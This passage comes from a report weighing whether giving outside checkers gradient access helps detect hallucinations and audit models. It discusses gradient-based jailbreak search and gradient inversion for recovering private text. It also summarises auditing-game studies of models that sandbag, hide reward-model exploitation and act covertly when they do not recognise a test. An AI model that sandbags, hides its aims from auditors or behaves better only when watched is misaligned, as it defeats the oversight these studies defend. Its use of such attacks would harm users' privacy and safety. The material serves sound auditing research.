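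### Checking the claims against the tables

Kamat and colleagues write that Grad Detect beats semantic entropy by 10 to 12 percentage points of accuracy, but their table shows a lead of 3.2 to 5.8 points. They also describe the lead over other methods as consistent across model sizes, but in accuracy it shrinks as models get larger. Between the smallest and largest models of each family, the lead over semantic entropy falls from 5.3 to 3.2 points for Qwen, from 5.8 to 3.6 for Falcon and from 5.5 to 3.3 for Gemma. The lead over confidence shrinks by about two points. In AUROC the gap stays near 0.06, so the trend may not mean much, but it is worth checking before extrapolating from 12 billion parameters to a frontier model.

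The text on activation probes contains a more important error. Kamat and colleagues write that the activation probe outperforms all output-level methods by two to six points, and they take this as confirmation that internal values hold information the output lacks. But in their tables, the probe scores below plain confidence for all eleven models, in both AUROC and accuracy. Either the text describes a different result or the probe was weak. It used only the last layer, while Grad Detect could use every layer.

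The abstract states that the final five layers concentrate over 97% of the useful signal. The basis for this claim is that accuracy using only those layers is 98 to 99% of the accuracy using all layers. But the first five layers alone reach about 97% of full accuracy, so the signal cannot be concentrated at the end. These percentages also make any subset of layers look better than it is, because a coin toss would already reach two-thirds of full accuracy. For Qwen2.5-3B, full accuracy is 26.2 points above chance. The last five layers alone retain 96% of that margin, and the first five retain 92%.

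The result also does not show that early layers contain information about whether an answer will be wrong. The backward pass runs from the output to the input, so an early layer's gradient has already passed through every later layer. A provider therefore saves time by using only the last five layers, since the backward pass can stop there, but saves almost none by using only the first five, since the pass must still go through all the later layers.

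Kamat and colleagues do not make clear whether they chose settings on the same questions they used to report accuracy. They describe splitting each balanced data set in half, with one half for the references and the other for training the classifier, but they describe no separate test set. They must have held out some data, because they stopped training early based on performance. The main results also use the best reference category for each model, but this can't have inflated the figures by much, because all twelve configurations are within two points of each other.

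### Gradients against activations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built much better activation probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They looked for hallucinations (false or invented statements) in long answers, specifically invented names, dates and citations. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe that takes a weighted sum of each token's activations reached an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 with small trainable additions to the model, known as adapters. A version of semantic entropy reached 0.71. The probe runs during the forward pass that writes the answer, so it adds almost no computation. It also marks which words are suspect, which is more useful to a doctor reading three paragraphs of advice than a single score for the whole answer. The labels were imperfect because the system that produced them caught 81% of errors that the researchers planted and wrongly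 flagged 16% of unaltered items.

Grad Detect, however, uses only the question, so the natural comparison is with an activation probe that also uses only the question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using activations from after the model read the question but before it wrote anything. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and outperformed both black-box methods and the models' stated confidence. Neither team compared the two approaches directly.

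One gradient study, *AURORA* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2026), did include a strong activation method, HARP, for comparison. *AURORA* takes the actual answer as the target and calculates how one training step on it would change the model's weights. The researchers expect a true answer to fit what the model has learned and need only a small, even adjustment, and a false one to change some parts of a weight matrix much more than others. A classifier then uses how unevenly the change is spread across each matrix's rows and columns, and how far it rotates the matrix's main directions. When the training and test questions came from the same set, both methods averaged 94 to 97% accuracy, but HARP's average was higher on all four models, by up to 1.8 points. These figures are not comparable with Grad Detect's, because the data seem to consist of ready-made pairs of questions and answers, and spotting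 another writer's false answer may be much easier than catching the model's own.

The least encouraging result comes from Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. They used the length of the gradient, not its direction, and had a theoretical reason to. Many different settings of the weights would have fitted the training data about equally well, so the weights are uncertain. If $g$ is the gradient of the probability $p$ that the model gives its answer, a small change $\delta$ in the weights changes $p$ by about $g \cdot \delta$. Assume that the weights are equally uncertain in every direction, with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

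$$\operatorname{Var}[p] \approx g^\top \operatorname{Cov}[\theta]\, g = \sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. A long gradient should therefore mean an unsure model. On four language models, the squared length predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.52 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on TruthfulQA, hardly better than chance. As Grünefeld and colleagues explain, a model can be just as settled on a false fact as on a true one.

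They also tried $p(1-p)$, which needs only the output probabilities, and it scored 0.60 on both sets. Adding the gradient raised the score significantly on TruthfulQA, to 0.63, but not on TriviaQA, where it reached 0.61. This small gain is the closest anyone comes to measuring what gradients would add for a checker that already had probabilities. Asking the model to judge its own answer against sampled alternatives did best on TriviaQA, at 0.69. The gradient's clear advantage was speed, since it was 46 to 107 times as fast as the sampling methods.

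Gradients may still be useful, because Grad Detect and AURORA learn from labelled examples which gradient directions go with errors, while gradient length ignores direction. But the two TriviaQA results show that a baseline's score can vary widely between papers. Semantic entropy scored 0.74 to 0.81 for Kamat and colleagues and 0.55 for Grünefeld and colleagues. The models and other details differed, but the gap is three times Grad Detect's advantage over semantic entropy. Only comparisons within a single paper are very informative, and even those depend on how hard the researchers tried to make the rival method work.

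Output-based methods that need less computation are improving too. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), from JPMorganChase, describes a score computed from how the model's uncertainty varies from token to token. The score needs only one forward pass and the logits, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that sample many answers. If that holds up, a checker with logits could match semantic entropy with less computation, and the case for gradients would depend on the last few points of accuracy. Activation probes have no clear lead over output-based methods either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested how well stated confidence matched actual success rates. Probes did best on the raw scores, but after a standard statistical correction most of the output-based methods matched or beat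 them.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

A detector can do well by recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this skill from the ability to tell right and wrong answers to the same question apart. Early in a model's reasoning, activations added little to comparisons across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still helped to distinguish between two answers to the same question.

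Grad Detect cannot do the second task, because it ignores the answer and so its AUROC within a question is 0.5 by construction. Its accuracy must come from differences between questions, and some of those may be visible in the wording. Kamat and colleagues did not test a classifier that reads only the question's text. Other studies have included text-based baselines. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), activation probes beat predictions based on a question's words and length. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the strongest baseline that needed no activations used eleven surface features of a model's written reasoning, such as how often the model checks itself or backtracks.

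A warning that a question is hard would still help the hospital. But if the checker could produce that warning from the question alone, the provider would have little reason to hand over anything.

### New subjects, languages and users

The hospital's checker would probably train its detector on public questions and apply it to patients' notes. Grad Detect's similar scores on four question sets do not show that a detector trained on one set would work on another.

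Zhang and colleagues ran that test by training detectors on each of four data sets and measuring their average accuracy over all four. AURORA beat HARP in 14 of 16 cases, but each average includes the set on which the detector was trained. Excluding that set, AURORA leads in 13 cases, and its average lead over all 16 is about four points. Three-quarters of that gain comes from detectors trained on one set, HaluEval. For the other three training sets, the average gain is about one point. Some transfers failed almost completely. For example, on Llama-3-8B, the detector trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, got 56% on HaluEval. If anything, the comparison puts AURORA at a disadvantage, because its cut-off for calling an answer false stayed fixed while the baselines generally used the best one.

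Transfer between languages is just as uneven for other internal signals. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained detectors on activations, attention patterns and token probabilities from six models, and tested how well they transferred between English and Arabic. It did not use gradients, though one feature, the average change in probability from one token to the next, is called a "probability gradient". For the multilingual model Aya-23, a detector trained on English had an AUROC of 0.83 on English and 0.73 on Arabic, while one trained on Arabic scored 0.57 on English. For SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, transfer in either direction gave about 0.43, which is worse than chance and means the detector tended to rate right answers as more likely to be wrong than actual wrong answers. For Phi-4-mini, AUROC did not fall when a detector trained on English was tested on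 Arabic.

For four of the six models, a detector trained on TruthfulQA questions translated into Arabic did better on HalluScore, a harder Arabic set, than one trained on HalluScore itself. Alansari and colleagues suggest that the detector learned more from TruthfulQA's cleaner examples. Each set has only about 200 test questions, so small differences are weak evidence. In the tests of transfer between languages, the researchers also rescaled the test set's features using the test set itself, so a checker would need a batch of answers in the new language before it could score the first one.

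A detector also has to keep working when the provider updates the model. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on three models and tested it on the fourth, it did no better than chance. Sometimes longer gradients went with right answers on the new model instead of wrong ones. A checker would need the provider's help to rebuild its references for each new version.

### Lessons from detectors of unsafe prompts

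Kamat and colleagues call Grad Detect the first comprehensive framework for detecting hallucinations from layer-wise gradients, but similar methods exist. A survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describes an earlier detector that fed gradients and embeddings (numerical representations of text) to a classifier. GradSafe, a 2024 method for spotting dangerous requests, is more similar. It pairs the request with "Sure", computes a gradient for selected weights and measures its cosine similarity to the average for known unsafe prompts. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026) adds "Sorry" as a second probe, giving it a pair much like Grad Detect's. According to *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025), cosine similarity can group prompts wrongly because it depends on the signs of the numbers. This objection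 would also apply to Grad Detect.

Unlike Grad Detect, GradSafe has been tested on real users' traffic. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) extended it to conversations in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* and ran it on Llama 3.1 8B. The harmful examples were 537 conversations in which people had tried to talk a model out of its rules. AUROC was 0.98 when these were compared with 183 harmless conversations written by another AI model, but fell to 0.76 when they were compared with 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chat logs. The cut-off that flagged 9% of the AI-written conversations flagged 91% of the WildChat conversations. Real people write about upsetting things, play roles and paste in odd text, and their gradients look more like those of attacks.

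On real traffic, the best setting scored each message separately and reached 0.81. The same setting performed at chance against attacks that build up gradually through innocent-looking messages. On Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models on which Grad Detect did well, no setting exceeded 0.59, even with references built for that model.

*SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a rival detector based on logits, includes GradSafe among its baselines. On Llama-3-8B, GradSafe let through 63% of attacks on average, ranging from 5% to 99% depending on the type of attack. It took 3.2 seconds per prompt and about 50 gigabytes of extra memory. Researchers proposing a rival method have no incentive to tune a baseline carefully, but Sheta and colleagues, who were extending GradSafe, also found that its performance depended on the type of attack.

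Predicting errors is a different task, and users don't try to disguise a question about a blood thinner. But the sensitivity to the harmless examples carries over. The clean trivia questions in Grad Detect's tests are more like the artificial conversations than like a doctor's hurried message with part of a patient record pasted in.

### What the accuracy means when errors are rare

Kamat and colleagues tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a hospital would not keep a model that was wrong half the time. Suppose 5% of its answers are wrong. Suppose also that the detector catches 77% of the wrong ones (its sensitivity) and clears 77% of the right ones (its specificity). The share of flagged answers that are wrong is then

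$$\frac{0.77 \times 0.05}{0.77 \times 0.05 + 0.23 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.0385}{0.257} \approx 15\%$$

On a day with 1,000 answers, the detector flags 257, of which about 38 are wrong and 219 are right. Doctors may stop reading the flags if six out of seven are false alarms. The detector also misses 11 or 12 wrong answers. If only 1% of answers were wrong, about 3% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

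The detector would still be useful. Of the answers it cleared, 1.5% would be wrong, compared with 5% of all answers, and staff who reviewed 257 answers at random would find only 13 errors. But the gradients' value depends on how much they improve on what the checker could do without them. On Qwen2.5-7B, Grad Detect's accuracy was about 77%, while plain confidence reached 72%. If confidence also had equal sensitivity and specificity, it would catch 36 of the 50 errors and raise 266 false alarms. With gradients, the checker would therefore catch two or three more errors per day and raise 47 or 48 fewer false alarms.

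The checker could also set a stricter cut-off. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.86 corresponds to about 78% accuracy, which matches Grad Detect's result on its largest model. A cut-off that flags only 4% of right answers would then catch about 41% of wrong ones. The hospital would get 58 or 59 alarms a day, about a third of them justified, and would miss 29 or 30 errors. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so reducing both would require better signals.

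### What remains untested

None of these experiments used a frontier model. Grad Detect tested models with up to 12 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion. Average accuracy over Zhang and colleagues' four data sets was 83% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 80% for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Outsiders cannot run such tests on a closed model because they cannot compute its gradients. The provider could run them and publish the results without releasing any gradients.

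Kamat and colleagues acknowledge another gap, mixture-of-experts models. Each expert has its own down-projection, whose gradient is zero for questions that do not use that expert. If two questions shared no experts in a layer, their similarity there would be zero even if the model was equally likely to get both wrong. Long prompts use most of the experts, so the effect may be mild, but for short questions the detector might measure which experts a question uses instead of how reliable the answer is.

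Wrong answers are likely to be harder to predict when a model reasons at length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, activation probes that used only the question became steadily worse at predicting success as GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer, and more complex probes got worse even faster. Success may depend on what happens during the reasoning, which a gradient computed from the question alone would also miss. AURORA uses the whole answer and scored 0.77 and 0.79 on worked mathematics problems with two models of about 10 billion parameters, but these were existing solutions, not reasoning that the models had just produced.

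For agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as search or a hospital's booking system, a checker must also decide which text to score. Adding context can make the score less accurate. When Sheta and colleagues scored all of a user's messages together instead of one at a time, AUROC on Llama fell from 0.81 to 0.74, apparently because harmless text diluted the signal. On Qwen, scoring the messages together worked better, so this result may not carry over. Scoring only the opening instruction avoids the dilution, but the score would be the same whether or not the agent later made a mistake, such as cancelling the wrong patient's appointment.

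## Controlled audits with different levels of access

Before the hospital checks individual answers, it has to decide whether to use the model at all, and it might hire an auditor to help. The auditor would look for faults that may appear only on inputs nobody has tried, such as a phrase that unlocks dangerous advice or an ability the model hides during tests. Several research groups have tested what auditors gain from access to a model's internals. Most gave auditors activations or let them retrain the model, and only one gave them gradients.

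### The argument for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so an audit based on outputs can show that a fault exists but not that none does. Companies have taken the opposite view. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They argue that auditors can use gradients to search for failures, explain decisions, and fine-tune the model.

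In the search for failures, the auditor wants a prompt that makes the model do something it should refuse to do. A common method starts with some text, sets the forbidden answer as the target, and looks for a token whose replacement would lower the loss. The input gradient estimates the effect of each replacement:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (e' - e) \cdot \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$$

Here $e$ is the list of numbers that represents the current token, $e'$ is the list for its replacement, and $\nabla_e \mathcal{L}$ is the input gradient at that position. A passage of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 640,000 single replacements. Without gradients, the auditor would need a forward pass to test each one, while a single backward pass estimates the effect of all of them. The estimates are rough because replacing a token is not a small change, so the auditor then runs the most promising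 candidates through the model.

Casper and colleagues concede that gradients help less with language than with images, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. Some black-box methods are also competitive with gradient-based ones for attacking language models. Auditors can also build an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one, which has worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2. The remaining advantage of gradients is variety, since gradient searches tend to find strings of gibberish that a human tester would never think to type.

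Gradients can also show which words influenced a decision. Casper and colleagues prefer this to asking the model, because models often describe their own reasoning inaccurately. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Alejandro Tlaie and Jimmy Farrell propose using gradients this way to look for discrimination. If sensitive attributes are consistently among the most influential words, the model may be treating people unfairly. But such attributes are sometimes relevant. Doctors, for example, use age and sex to estimate kidney function. The paper also proposes using gradients to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A gradient describes the model only near the input that produced it, though, so an auditor who never enters the trigger may see nothing unusual. Tlaie and Farrell base both proposals on earlier research and report no experiment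 of their own.

The best evidence for deeper access comes from fine-tuning, training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Developers use it to suppress harmful abilities, and auditors can use it to test whether those abilities come back. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from an open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then tried to recover it with five attacks that changed only the input and six that altered the model's weights or activations.

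The original model scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, where guessing gives about 0.25. The best version from each method scored between 0.24 and 0.32. The strongest input attack raised no version above 0.39, but the strongest tampering attack brought seven of the eight back to at least 0.57. The eighth often struggled to write fluent text. Fine-tuning could undo the best methods within 16 steps. Tampering also helped predict how well input attacks would work when the developer had not prepared for them. Fine-tuning usually did better than any of these input attacks, so it gave a cautious estimate of their success.

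Two of the five input attacks used gradients, so an auditor who used gradients only to search for prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. However, Che and colleagues required each attack to work on every question at once, which may understate what a search could find for one question. Fine-tuning uses a gradient at every step, but the provider can compute it and update the weights on its own machines. The auditor only has to send the examples and then question the altered model. Evidence that auditors need fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that they need to receive gradients.

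### Access, data and computing power varied together

Goyal and colleagues compared the value of deeper model access with that of other resources an auditor could have. They simulated audits with small neural networks, called probes, and varied how much of the model each probe could access, how many queries it had, and how many parameters it used. No probe received gradients. The deepest access was to activations, which the probes received one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

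| Audit task | Deeper access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detecting swapped responses | AUROC rises by 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first visible hidden layer and by 0.01 or less with each further one | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and by 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

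For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data about two groups of people. The probe had to estimate the difference between the groups' average predictions:

$$\Delta = \big|\, \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A = 0] \,\big|$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's prediction and $A$ marks the group. The definition contains only outputs, which is why internals added so little. If an auditor simply compares averages, with $n$ yes-or-no predictions split evenly between the groups, the typical sampling error is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.5 for four queries and 0.1 for a hundred. This weakens the case for finding discrimination with gradients, at least when discrimination means a gap in outcomes. Casper and colleagues would reply that a model can pass a statistical test and still reason in a biased way.

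The second task was to catch a developer who answers one query with the model's response to another. The simulated developer chose a similar input with the opposite prediction and about the same confidence. With predictions alone, the probe had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. The logit added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first layer helped because it carries information about the input that later layers have lost.

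A genuine parameter gradient would have made this task easy. The first layer's part of the gradient reveals the input, up to its scale, and the auditor could compare that with the query. But a developer who knew this could substitute the correct input in that part, so the gradient of a single layer protects only weakly against deliberate cheating.

In the lie detection task, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's hidden layers, it reached an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Full access added 0.21 to the AUROC for Mistral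 but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the training kind to 0.67 on the others. When a model lied by changing its answer under pressure, the probes performed at chance for Llama and Mistral. For this kind of lie, performance peaked with access to log-probabilities and was worse with more access. Training on more transcripts also often made transfer to new kinds of lie worse. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of an instruction to deceive, which are missing when a model lies for another reason. Nobody knows whether probes trained on gradients would transfer better, but on the training kind of lie, gradients could add almost nothing for an auditor who can already see one hidden layer.

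### Auditing games

Goyal and colleagues specified which fault their probes should detect, whereas in an auditing game one team hides a fault in a model and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams discovered this aim. Goyal and colleagues attribute the success to access to the weights and training data, and note that the team with only an API, the ordinary interface for sending queries, failed.

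The losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights, though that result is often cited in favour of white-box access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, attributes success largely to samples of the training data. If that is right, a provider could help auditors more by sharing data than by sharing anything computed from the weights. No team had the weights without the data, or the data without the weights, so the game can't show which helps more.

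A later game comes closer to testing whether gradients help, because its rules barred them at first. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models. Two were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could, and three were harmless. Two of the harmless models had odd habits meant to look suspicious, and the third was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look larger. In the first phase, the auditors could read transcripts, vary prompts and probe activations, but could not train the models or use gradient-based information. They spent up to 160 person-hours and judged one model correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they recommended for use, Cedar, was sandbagging.

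In the second phase, the auditors had up to 80 more person-hours and could train the models. One correct worked example was enough to bring out Cedar's hidden ability. The auditors also cleared a harmless model, but they became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, which they had caught in the first phase, and finished with two right out of five. They ran out of time to train that sandbagger on the task where it was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have exposed it, but training also improved some harmless models, so it would still have caused false alarms. The auditors used this access to fine-tune, and there is no sign that they inspected any gradients.

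Human teams can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They gave it different tools to investigate 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, which required no access to the target's internals.

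The white-box tools read or changed activations, and none used gradients. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only mild training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered average success by three to four percentage points. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misread, and others led it to pursue wrong explanations. A provider could therefore supply excellent gradients without improving the audit if the auditor can't interpret them.

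Black-box tools fail badly on some faults. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that such audits missed a model's hidden loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom it favoured. But all of these controlled audits use planted faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary with how the developer planted the faults and may not carry over to those that arise naturally.

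A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites an experiment with OpenAI's o3. Removing remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, tests of internal activity found unspoken awareness of evaluation in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Apollo Research evaluates models professionally and would benefit from the access it recommends, but these experiments did need editable reasoning or activations, which ordinary customers don't get, though they didn't need gradients.

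### A test that supplied gradients

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) compared gradients with other kinds of information given to an AI auditor. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by secret rules. Each case a model decided had ten labelled fields, and the model's rule depended on one to four of them. In one scenario, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight was low and logging was off. The auditor saw ten cases with the model's decisions, worked out a rule, and used it to predict the model's decisions on new cases.

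Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explanation. This matters because deeper access adds nothing if the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on the gain:

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}(D, V, W) - \mathrm{Acc}(D, V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

$\mathrm{Acc}$ is the best possible accuracy, $D$ the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the output of the white-box tool. $I$ measures how much information that output adds about the decision $Y$ on a new case $X$, beyond what the auditor already knows. If it adds none, the gain in accuracy is zero. Otherwise the limit is loose, because a gain of five percentage points requires only 0.005 nats of information.

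For models with no training in explanation, the auditor correctly predicted 75.0% of decisions without any tool. Input gradients raised this to 77.9%, and relevance patching, a related method that changes the rules of the backward pass, raised it to 79.7%. The gains were similar for models that gave false explanations. For models that gave true explanations, asking the model worked best, at 81.8%. Tools based on activations did not reliably help with any of the three groups.

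The gradients did contain information about which fields belonged to the secret rule. After controlling for a field's identity and value, its membership in the rule explained 19% of the variation in plain gradient scores and 56% in relevance patching scores, but at most about 2% in scores from the activation-based tools. Those tools' scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not it affected the decision.

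But an auditor could get much the same benefit without access to gradients. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, about as well as the plain gradient. The program had an advantage because it searched only for trees, and the rule was a tree. Relevance patching's lead also shrank as examples were added. It was about ten points with only three examples, so the gradients were partly a substitute for queries. A provider that didn't want to release gradients could offer more queries instead. Auditors who wanted the larger gain from relevance patching would need the provider to run a modified backward pass, because ordinary gradients would not be enough.

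Zhong and colleagues caution that their rules were artificial and their models small. Real faults rarely depend on four labelled fields. The researchers take the poor results of most tools as a warning, because a real audit would be harder.

### Can a provider fake the gradient?

All of these tests assume that the provider isn't trying to deceive the auditor. A provider could alter its model so that even the true gradients are misleading, because a small change to a model's output can greatly change its gradient. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000x)$ to the output changes it by at most 0.001 but changes the gradient by up to 10.

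Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did this to classifiers built on BERT, an early language model. They measured the importance of each word by

$$a_i = \frac{|\nabla_{x_i} \mathcal{L} \cdot x_i|}{\sum_j |\nabla_{x_j} \mathcal{L} \cdot x_j|}$$

where $x_i$ is the list of numbers representing word $i$. They then trained a small second network to give nearly the same output for every text but to have large gradients on an irrelevant word, such as the first. Adding its output to the classifier's left 99% of predictions unchanged in a test of whether film reviews were positive. The first word had ranked as most important in 8% of reviews, and after the change it did so in more than 99%. Wang and colleagues also hid the bias of a classifier that had learned to associate surgeons with men. The weights of the two networks can be merged and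 shuffled to make the addition hard to spot.

The integrated gradients method resisted this manipulation because it adds up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, so steep rises and falls cancel out, as they would for the sine wave. With this method, the first word ranked highest in only 2.8% of reviews, but this rose to 48% when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients. The method also needs gradients at points between the two inputs. Those points don't correspond to any text, so a service that accepts only text couldn't provide those gradients.

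Research on image models also shows that a model's outputs on real data do not determine its gradients, because a gradient includes directions in which real data never varies. If every real input has $x_2 = 0$, adding $100x_2$ to the output changes no prediction on real data but adds 100 to one entry of every gradient. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a developer can make a model produce arbitrary explanations while keeping its class probabilities the same for all the data. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023), an extra term in the training objective made input gradients highlight a meaningless patch in the corner of each image without reducing accuracy.

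Someone trying to cheat can also alter the input instead of the model. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes image changes that are too small to see but completely alter the explanation, and it found that smoothing the explanation helps. In *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2025), changes to images degraded even integrated gradients without changing the predictions.

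None of these experiments attacked a detector of wrong answers like Grad Detect. A checker can guard against manipulation by testing such a detector on questions with known answers, which it cannot do with word-importance scores. If the provider has made the gradients meaningless, the detector's accuracy will fall to chance. To avoid being caught, the provider would have to recognise the test questions so that it could give informative gradients for them and misleading ones for other questions.

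The provider could also leave the model unaltered and invent the numbers it sends. Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers of activations are harder to fake than one output, provided the auditor can check them for consistency over many samples. They did not test forged activations, since their dishonest developer always sent genuine values from the wrong input. Gradients allow similar checks. The output layer's gradient must match the probabilities returned with the answer, and the probabilities and hidden states must fit the same fixed weight matrix across prompts. Once the checker has worked out that matrix, it can use it to test every new gradient.

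An attacker can use these same equations to recover the output layer, so a provider that releases enough to make this kind of forgery detectable also reveals that layer's weights. The checks can still fail, because a provider could multiply every hidden state by the same invertible matrix $S$ and the gradients would still fit the probabilities and a fixed set of weights. If $S$ stretched one direction enormously, most of the hidden states would look alike, and a score based on the angle between gradients would be much less useful. Gradients from deeper layers would constrain the provider further but would also expose more of the model.

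Consistency checks also cannot detect a provider that computes everything correctly on a different model, such as the cheaper substitutes that Brundage and colleagues describe, because the substitute's activations, probabilities and gradients would all agree with one another. An auditor could save gradients from the model it approved, then repeat the same questions later and compare the results. This would catch a careless substitution, since even models that give identical answers can have different parameter gradients. But a provider that recognised the questions could send them to the approved model and everyone else's to the substitute. The auditor would therefore have to hide its questions among ordinary traffic or rely on attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the software it is running.

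## Experiments on recovering private text from gradients

A checker that receives gradients for ordinary traffic may be able to recover the text of that traffic. Researchers have studied this kind of recovery, called gradient inversion, mostly in federated learning. An attacker who knows the model's weights can usually recover a short text from its gradient almost word for word. Gradients have been much less useful for identifying a model's training data.

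### Inversion as a matching problem

Suppose an attacker has the model and the gradient $g$ of a text they can't see. They can compute the gradient of any other text, so they can search for the one whose gradient matches:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x') - g \rVert^2$$

Here $x'$ is a candidate text, $\theta$ is the weights, and $x^*$ is the best match. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu and colleagues started with random numbers as the input, computed their gradient, and measured its distance from $g$. They then adjusted the input to reduce this distance, keeping the weights fixed, and repeated the process many times. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) counts one forward and two backward passes per step, because the second backward pass carries the mismatch back to the input. The survey reports that the method could separate at most eight images whose gradients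 had been averaged, and it still listed transformers as future work.

Text is harder to recover than images because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted in small steps. The usual solution is to adjust the list of numbers that represents each token and then pick the nearest real token. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025) says this tends to find the right words in the wrong order, because a token's identity affects its representation more than its position does. LAMP (Mislav Balunović and colleagues, 2022) alternates between adjusting the numbers and rearranging the tokens, using a second language model to favour arrangements that read like natural text.

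### Exact recovery

*DAGER* (2024) introduced an attack that avoids the matching problem. It relies on a weight matrix's gradient being the product of the layer's inputs and a second matrix, which is also what makes the gradient compressible. In the first layer of a transformer, the inputs are the representations of the query's tokens, so every column of the gradient is a mixture of those representations. For each token in the vocabulary, the attacker tests whether its representation is also such a mixture.

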